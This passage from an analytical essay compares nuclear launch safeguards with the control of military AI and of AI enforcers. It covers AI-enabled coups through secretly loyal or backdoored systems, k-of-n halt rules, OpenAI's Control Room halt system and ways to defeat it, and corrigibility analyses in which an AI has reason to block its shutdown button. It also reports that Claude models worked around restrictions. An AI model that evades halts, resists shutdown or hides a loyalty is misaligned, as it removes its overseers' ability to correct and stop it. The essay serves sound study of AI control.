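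Other reformers would leave the decision with elected politicians. In 2018 the physicists Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright and the policy scholar Steve Fetter suggested that the president should need the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The government already keeps track of successors so it can find them in an emergency. Under this 3-of-3 rule, one unreachable person could block a proper order, unless the rule lapsed when someone could not be found.

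Winnefeld's proposal, "decide under attack", covers the case in which the military wakes the president with a warning of attack. A president who is unsure about the warning could order a response that begins a few hours later, using submarines, bombers that have already taken off and any land-based missiles that survive. The president could cancel the order before anything launches if the warning proved false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and killed the president. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, this would let a leader wait without giving up retaliation, but a president would have to give the order each time.

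Winnefeld sorts the outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. Two of the four combinations, failing to answer a real attack and retaliating when there was no attack, are disasters that ought to be preventable. A delayed order avoids both. The only danger he sees is a remote one, that a false warning and a presidential order might coincide with the loss of the president or the whole command system, with no successor available to cancel the order.

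Winnefeld treats this combination as a coincidence, but it may not be one. He mentions that a cyber attack could generate a false warning. An intruder who could do that might also be able to cut the links that carry the cancellation, and the forces would then attack because nobody had told them to stop. Under the bombers' old fail-safe rule, by contrast, crews returned home unless they received an order to proceed. A delayed response could not use that default and still deter an enemy who planned to destroy Washington. A public rule requiring several separate channels to fail before the order takes effect would reduce the danger but not remove it.

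Ford would leave launch procedures alone and reduce the reasons for haste. He is sceptical of de-alerting, which means physical changes that delay any launch by hours, days or longer. Both countries took forces off alert in 1991, but mostly forces they meant to scrap, so the precedent is weak. Ford prefers missile defences and command links that could survive an attack, so that a president could credibly wait for the first explosions. Few people object to the command links except over their cost. Missile defence is more doubtful, because Russian leaders who feared losing their ability to retaliate might launch sooner.

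| Proposal | Reckless order for a first strike | Mistaken response to a false warning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman's certification | Two officials can stop an invalid or illegal order | Not covered | The president appoints both officials |
| H.R. 669 and S. 192 | Congress must authorize it | Depends on what counts as a strike | Slow and public; weaker threats on behalf of allies |
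| Consent of two successors | Either can refuse | Covered if there is time to ask them | One absence can block a proper order |
| Winnefeld's delayed response | Not covered | Hours in which to cancel | An order may stand because nobody can cancel it |
| Ford's defences and surviving links | Not covered | Less pressure to fire early | Expense; possible Russian reaction |

Opponents of requiring a second person's consent usually argue first that it would take too long. This objection is strong against any rule that applies during a missile attack, but weak against a rule limited to first use, where the United States chooses the moment. A preemptive strike falls between these cases. A president might have intelligence that North Korea was about to launch and want to destroy its missiles first, and even an hour's consultation could then be too long. Supporters of reform answer that a second person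 should examine exactly this kind of intelligence, and they can cite the Chinese ship as a fresh example.

The deterrence argument against requiring Congress to vote before a first use of nuclear weapons concerns allies. The United States has promised to defend countries such as South Korea and Poland, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and has never ruled out using them first. If Congress had to vote beforehand, an enemy planning a conventional invasion might discount the threat, and allies might want nuclear weapons of their own. It is hard to measure how much a threat of first use deters, but allies do worry about losing it.

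Voters elect the president but not the secretary of defense or the attorney general, so an appointed official who blocked a president's decision would weaken the civilian control that sole authority was meant to protect. Betts and Waxman partly avoid this problem by having the officials judge only whether an order is valid and legal, but their rule would let through a terrible order that met both tests. As McKeon told the senators, a president could also dismiss an official who refused, though a dismissal takes time and alerts other people. Requiring consent from elected successors answers the democratic objection better, but it gives a share of the decision to a Speaker who may belong to the opposing party.

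### The debate since the war with Iran began

None of these proposals had become law when the United States began its strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The war revived the debate. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that the president showed many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise and indefensible use of nuclear weapons. Its appeal to senior officials as well as Congress amounts to asking those officials to intervene as Schlesinger and Milley did. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that by November more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. These appeals show that people were alarmed, but they are not evidence of a plan to use nuclear weapons.

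The administration has moved towards giving the president more nuclear options. In testimony that Klippenstein (2026) published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said it was "increasing options available to the President" to deter or respond to a nuclear contingency. Supporters think that a president who can choose only huge strikes may not be credible. On 24 November, Democratic senators urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to abandon the strategy of building up "tactical" weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2026). They warned that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more usable. More options do not change the president's sole authority, but they may make an order easier to give and, because the strike would look limited, harder for an officer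 to refuse as unlawful.

Congress has failed to restrain even the conventional war. The Senate rejected two measures to limit it in July 2026, by 47 votes to 49 and then 49 to 50, while the House passed one by 214 to 208, according to *Is Congress Now Irrelevant on Issues of War and Peace?* (2026). The two first-use bills were still in committee that summer and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. The Democrats won the November elections, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, sees no direct way for that victory to end the conflict, which continued in late November. Sponsors can reintroduce the first-use bill in the new Congress, but a president could veto it. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, far more than the war measures received in either.

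## Applying the nuclear record to AI forces and AI enforcers, 2025 to 2026

US law still lets a president order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so one of the few remaining checks is that someone lower down might refuse or hesitate. Soviet commanders provided such a check in August 1991, when they reportedly agreed to keep the coup plotters' orders from reaching their forces. This check would disappear if machines replaced the people who might refuse. Torges (2026) looks to nuclear command for a substitute in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could change society.

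### An army that cannot refuse

Torges describes an army as a network in which orders become more specific as they travel down. An order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller ones, such as steering a ship to certain coordinates or firing at a particular target. The army can act as a unit because people at each level nearly always do what their superiors ask. But they keep a little independence. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit the situation on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. A corrupt or deceived general therefore does not automatically control everyone below.

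Machines have begun to replace people at the bottom of this network. Under the "loyal wingman" model, which the US Air Force is pursuing with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the crew of one plane directs a handful of drones. Human wingmen could have objected to an order. A drone mothership would go further. It could take a general goal, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and work out each drone's movements and targets. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop this replacement from continuing upward until a single person commands an entirely automated force. Such a force would act very quickly, and it would carry out a corrupted order as smoothly as a proper one.

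A foreign enemy could exploit this by hacking the few systems that direct the rest. An insider, perhaps the lawful leader, could use the force to stage a coup. The machines might also make a catastrophic mistake or pursue aims of their own. Torges stresses that the danger grows long before the force has no humans left in it, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

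Suppose, for illustration, that a coup order has to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 30 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If machines that always obey replace eight of the officers, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. Designers could train the machines to refuse unlawful orders too, but copies of one model would probably judge the same order in the same way. If that model had a 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one copy refuses would stay near 30 percent, however many copies the army used.

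Torges expects armed forces to automate even if nobody sets out to concentrate control. Autonomous systems could provide more capability for less money, and they do not tire or freeze in combat. A country whose rival automates may feel compelled to do the same.

### Who wants each safeguard

Nuclear forces have long put overwhelming power in the hands of a few people, and Torges groups the safeguards that nuclear states developed into three kinds. Integrity of command ensures that a force acts only on genuine orders, by authenticating messages cryptographically and hardening the systems that carry them. Containment limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach and avoids weaknesses shared by the whole force, so that a compromise affects only part of it. Soundness of command checks the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party to agree before the force acts or by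 letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Rulers have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control against hackers and faulty machines. But soundness restricts rulers, and they usually have to agree to it first. The American record fits this pattern well, since presidents have backed coded locks since 1962, but no proposal to require a second person's consent has become law.

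The people who have to install a safeguard may dislike it even if the ruler wants it. The Joint Chiefs resisted Kennedy's locks, and Strategic Air Command for years left its Minuteman crews everything they needed to complete the enabling step. A similar evasion would be harder to spot in an automated force, because a software check that approves every request looks much like a working one from outside. An inspector would have to send false orders and see whether the system rejects them.

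A ruler and his commanders can also disagree about containment. A leader who fears a coup may like having several separate forces, just as Indian politicians like having several agencies hold the parts of a bomb. A commander preparing for war will want a single network, because speed and coordination are the main reasons to automate.

Autocrats may do little to help with soundness because, as an AI Frontiers article argues, they are especially unwilling to leave consequential decisions to anyone else. China's "Chairman Responsibility System", for example, reserves operational authority over nuclear weapons for one man. The article offers this as reassurance that such leaders will not let AI start a nuclear war. It is less reassuring in Torges's scenario, where the leader still makes every decision but the people who could refuse are gone.

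If rulers resist soundness because it limits them, the best time to require it is before they command an automated force. A legislature could refuse to fund such a force unless using it requires a second party's consent. If the legislature waits, it might need the agreement of the person who already controls the force.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a longer account of the insider threat that Torges describes. It argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coup plotters have always needed people to carry weapons, run ministries and keep quiet, and the Soviet coup of 1991 failed partly because important units refused to help.

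The paper describes three ways around this need for helpers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into military robots, so that they pass every test and later obey a hidden master. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use the systems' skill at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until a coup is possible.

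Secret loyalty is the hardest of these to address with nuclear methods. An authorization code proves who sent an order, but a machine secretly loyal to someone else can act without any order that a guard could check. In the nearest nuclear parallel, Pakistan refused American locks, fearing they might contain something to disable its weapons. Pakistan could build its own locks. A government with enough money could likewise build its own AI, but the government would still have to trust the people who trained it.

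In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. They warn that this exclusive access could let power build up undetected until it disrupts democratic institutions. They recommend limiting which employees can use which systems, creating two internal bodies to oversee that use, and disclosing important information to government agencies. The access limits are a form of containment, and the oversight bodies are closer to soundness. But if both bodies answer to the same chief executive, they are a weak check on a coup led by that person, so disclosure to the government matters more in that case.

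Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) shows that a natural rule, under which an AI system refuses to help with anything illegal, depends heavily on how designers translate the law into instructions. Lawful orders can still produce intolerable results under this rule, for instance by concentrating power at home.

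Davidson also lists cases in which deference fails because the human authority is compromised or the chain of command is slow or unclear. Soviet forces faced both a compromised authority and an unclear chain of command in August 1991. The defence minister legitimately held his office, and the president was silent. A machine told to obey the minister whenever it could not reach the president would have helped the plotters. If it had been told to wait for the president, it could have been useless after a real decapitation strike. Soviet commanders relied instead on their own judgement.

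### The nuclear devices applied to an AI enforcer

An AI enforcer is an AI system with coercive power and a narrow mandate to uphold certain rules. Because it has this mandate, it could often act without a fresh order, unlike armies and police forces, which take orders from people. For example, several countries might agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and set up an AI system that can cut off electricity to a data centre that exceeds the limit. The system would have to act whenever somebody broke the rule and never otherwise. Anyone who seized it could shut down a rival's computing industry.

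Separate enabling and authorization codes would work well here. The breakers that cut the power could have a coded lock. An agency with no say over when to act would hold the enabling code, and a council of the member states would hold the authorization code. Someone who forged the council's approval still could not cut the power without the enabling code. This would be stricter than the American nuclear arrangement, in which the same headquarters can send both codes. The lock would have to be in hardware that the enforcer does not run, since otherwise the enforcer could unlock the breakers itself.

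A developer could use a similar enabling step in research. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Like an enabling code, the documentation would permit a run without ordering it. Its value would depend on who approves it, because a team that approves its own documentation would be in the same position as the Minuteman crews before 1977.

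The council could also adopt a k-of-n rule, under which, for example, any three of its five members must approve each cut-off. This would make the enforcer harder to seize, provided the members judge the evidence separately. If all five read the enforcer's own summary of the data, an error in it would reach them all. The boarding operation that Keating discusses got as far as it did because people at several levels relied on one chatbot's answer. Council members could send inspectors to the data centre instead, but the forbidden training run might be over before the inspectors reported back.

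Dividing the enforcer into several systems would limit the damage if one were compromised. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance per year of taking over any one system. With a single worldwide enforcer, the chance of losing everything is also 1 percent. With five regional enforcers of independent design, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 4.9 percent, but the chance of losing all five falls to one in ten billion. If all five run the same model, and an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a flaw that works on every copy, division only halves the risk of total loss. Five different designs, however, may interpret the rule differently and treat similar data centres unequally.

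In the Minuteman force, other crews have time to veto a lone crew's launch vote. AI enforcers could check one another in the same way, with each announcing a cut-off and waiting while the others examine its evidence. The delay would do little harm when a training run lasts for months, but the method would be useless for an enforcer that had to stop a drone in flight. Peers built on the same model might share the misjudgement they were supposed to catch. An attacker could also use one captured peer to veto everything, so a majority would need the power to override it, as in the Minuteman force.

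Eisenhower's commanders held their emergency authority only until they could reach the president again. An enforcer's authority could expire on a fixed date unless the council renewed it. With a thirty-day term, a hijacker could keep the enforcer's powers for up to a month, but a two-day communications failure would usually do no harm. With a one-day term, the hijacker would lose those powers within a day, but the same two-day failure would disarm the enforcer, and a country planning to break the agreement could cause such a failure deliberately. The designers could reduce this tradeoff by letting the power to cut electricity expire sooner than the power to observe. They would also have to prevent the enforcer from altering the clock, and the council would have to avoid renewing the mandate out of habit.

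### Aims, copies and constant use

Nuclear engineers designed locks for warheads, which have no aims and cannot copy themselves, study their locks or persuade a guard to open them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models worked around restrictions or took other unintended actions, with minimal real-world impact. An AI enforcer's lock may therefore have to withstand the enforcer itself as well as thieves and disloyal staff. Secrecy would protect the lock less, because the enforcer might learn how it works.

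Custody mattered more than coded locks in past coups and mutinies, but it protects AI models less well because they can be copied. The Atomic Energy Commission could count its bombs and put guards around them. A thief can copy a model's file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The physical parts of an enforcer are easier to guard. If the breakers accept commands only from particular machines in particular buildings, a copy running elsewhere cannot cut the power, although it might still deceive those machines.

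Enforcement is also continuous, whereas no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Suppose an enforcer makes 1,000 decisions a day. If it wrongly cuts off a data centre once in every million decisions, it will do so about every 1,000 days. At one error in 10,000 decisions, it will do so about every ten days. The Department of Defense can hope never to see a warhead detonate in a fire, because such fires are rare. Designers who expect millions of decisions have to assume that some will be wrong, so they should think more about whether the damage is reversible. Cutting the power to an unoccupied data centre is much easier to undo than firing on a building.

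Long operation can expose faults that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it with difficult problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, began monitoring whole tasks instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. An AI enforcer would run even longer, and pausing it for a few weeks could leave the rule unenforced.

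A locked nuclear weapon still deters as long as the enemy believes that someone can unlock it in time. An inert enforcer might also deter for short periods, but if it stays inert through an actual breach, it has failed at its only task. Failing safe, as Narang calls it, would then amount to failing impotent. A country that wanted to break the training limit could defeat the enforcer without capturing it, by finding a reliable way to trigger the safety mechanism that turns it off.

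### Whether the machine will accept a halt

A corrigible system accepts correction or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Nate Soares and colleagues showed in *Corrigibility* (2015) why such a system is hard to build. They considered an AI system with a goal and a shutdown button. If the system scores higher by pursuing its goal than by shutting down, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If shutting down scores higher, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its operators. Making the two scores equal removes both motives, but it also leaves the system with no reason to keep the button working or to build the same shutdown behaviour into other systems it creates. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

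In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a machine that is unsure what people want and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is about to do something harmful. Suppose an enforcer considers an action that has a 70 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 unit on average. Letting a person with perfect judgement decide is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 units, because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. If the person has a probability e of misjudging the action, whether it is good or harmful, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below about 0.46.

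The result changes if the enforcer is certain that the action is good, because deferring then gains it nothing and loses something each time the person errs. Enforcement may encourage this certainty, because the people who most want to switch an enforcer off will include those breaking the rule. Both papers analyse idealized agents that calculate the value of every option. Current AI models do not work so neatly, so the papers are better evidence about which incentives to avoid than about how a particular model will behave.

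Perfect obedience would not solve the problem. Davidson's hard cases include a conflict between submitting to retraining and preventing harm, and a compromised human authority. An enforcer that stops for anyone with the right code will also stop for someone who stole it, but if it first judges whether the person deserves obedience, it may refuse a proper order.

### The shutdown order's own always/never problem

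A halt must always work when the proper people order it, and nobody else should be able to cause one. Suppose seven people hold halt keys. When a halt is needed, each is unreachable with probability 0.1. In a separate calculation, each is captured with probability 0.02, and captured keyholders use their keys as the attacker wishes. Both probabilities are illustrative, and both calculations treat keyholder failures as independent. The binomial formula for k-of-n rules gives these results.

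| Keyholders needed to halt | False halt | Proper halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 0.0079 | 0.000006 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

Raising the threshold from two keyholders to four makes a false halt about 1,500 times less likely, but it makes a proper halt more than 400 times more likely to fail. Captured keyholders could also refuse to help with a proper halt. If each keyholder has a 0.12 probability of being either unreachable or captured, the chance of failure with a threshold of four doubles to about 0.0054.

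The best threshold depends on which error does more damage. If attempts to cause a false halt are as common as real needs for a halt, a threshold of three gives the least expected harm as long as a failed halt is no more than about 45 times as bad as a false one. Above that, two is better. A dangerous enforcer that nobody can stop could easily be more than 45 times as bad as a day without enforcement, which favours the lower threshold. For permission to use force, wrongful approval is usually the worse error, since an attack may be irreversible. The council could therefore require four keys to use force and two to stop it.

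If any two keyholders can halt an AI enforcer, two captured keyholders could disarm it whenever they liked. One remedy is to make a two-person halt expire after a day unless four people confirm it. But the enforcer would then resume work automatically if too few people confirmed the halt, which is most dangerous if its own actions have cut those people off. Requiring four people to restart the enforcer would be safer, but it would again make a halt easy to prolong for anyone who wants the rule it enforces to go unenforced.

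### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI has built a working halt system for a simpler purpose. *Control Room*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the AI models running across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job, and it is also designed so that output stops if the system itself goes down.

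凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the models in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alarm or pause the task directly. To stop a task, the monitoring system sends the task's identification number to Control Room. The next time the task tries to run the model, the software that runs the model checks the task's permission and blocks it if Control Room has marked it as stopped. The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and aims to make the halt immediate.

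A research task thus runs on permission that somebody can withdraw at any time, and if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software denies every request by default. The Air Force's old fail-safe rule for bombers worked the same way. Control Room can favour "never" so strongly because OpenAI loses some time and money when an experiment is interrupted. Any one monitoring system can also pause a task by itself. This is a 1-of-n rule, which produces the most false halts of the rules in the table.

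An enforcer with the same default would give rule-breakers an obvious target, because disabling its control system would disable the enforcement. An accident could also disable the control system. On 9 July 2025, well before Control Room, OpenAI engineers deployed a faulty change to a control cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also ran some customer services. ChatGPT's search function had many more errors for about 35 minutes, and one of the company's models became less reliable for about 20. OpenAI then added safeguards to keep customer services off that cluster, a simple form of containment.

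Control Room also works only where OpenAI controls the computers. It stops a model by refusing requests to run it, so it could not stop a stolen copy on someone else's machines. The company therefore needs other barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from later the same month, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, including isolation during research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, models are trained without an internet connection, and the training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway.

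### How far the comparison can go

One could argue that the nuclear comparison is misleading because warheads change much less than AI models. Plutonium is scarce and difficult to make, and a warhead made of it behaves in much the same way for decades, so engineers could spend years on a single switch. AI models change within months, so a safeguard borrowed from nuclear weapons might pass every test on one model and fail on its successor. OpenAI treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that nuclear power stations and aircraft makers use, as a distant goal because new abilities bring new complexity.

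The nuclear record is also weak evidence about which safeguards matter, since it includes no known unauthorized detonation. The evidence it does contain often suggests that loyal or cautious people mattered, and Torges worries about forces that no longer have such people. A government that copied the locks and codes but removed the people might be removing the more important safeguard.

Another objection is that the comparison draws attention to the wrong danger. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest, and doubts that rogue AI will overthrow governments by force. Steckler fears that dramatic scenarios will put off officials who might otherwise deal with poorly controlled military AI, which is already a large threat without any takeover. This is a good argument against assuming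 that a rogue machine could easily take control of an army. It applies less to the insider described by Torges and the coup paper, who would already command one. Steckler also thinks that many remedies for the nearer dangers would reduce the more extreme ones.

The nuclear record is a better guide to how people will behave than to how machines will. Officers resisted safeguards that slowed them down and presidents declined to limit themselves, for reasons that did not depend on the physics of the bomb. The people who build and command AI forces will face the same temptations. Anyone reviewing an AI enforcer can also use the distinction between authority and ability to ask who may order it to act, who could make it act without permission, and who could stop it. If the answer to all three questions is the same few administrators, the enforcer has a single point of failure, whatever its written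 mandate requires.
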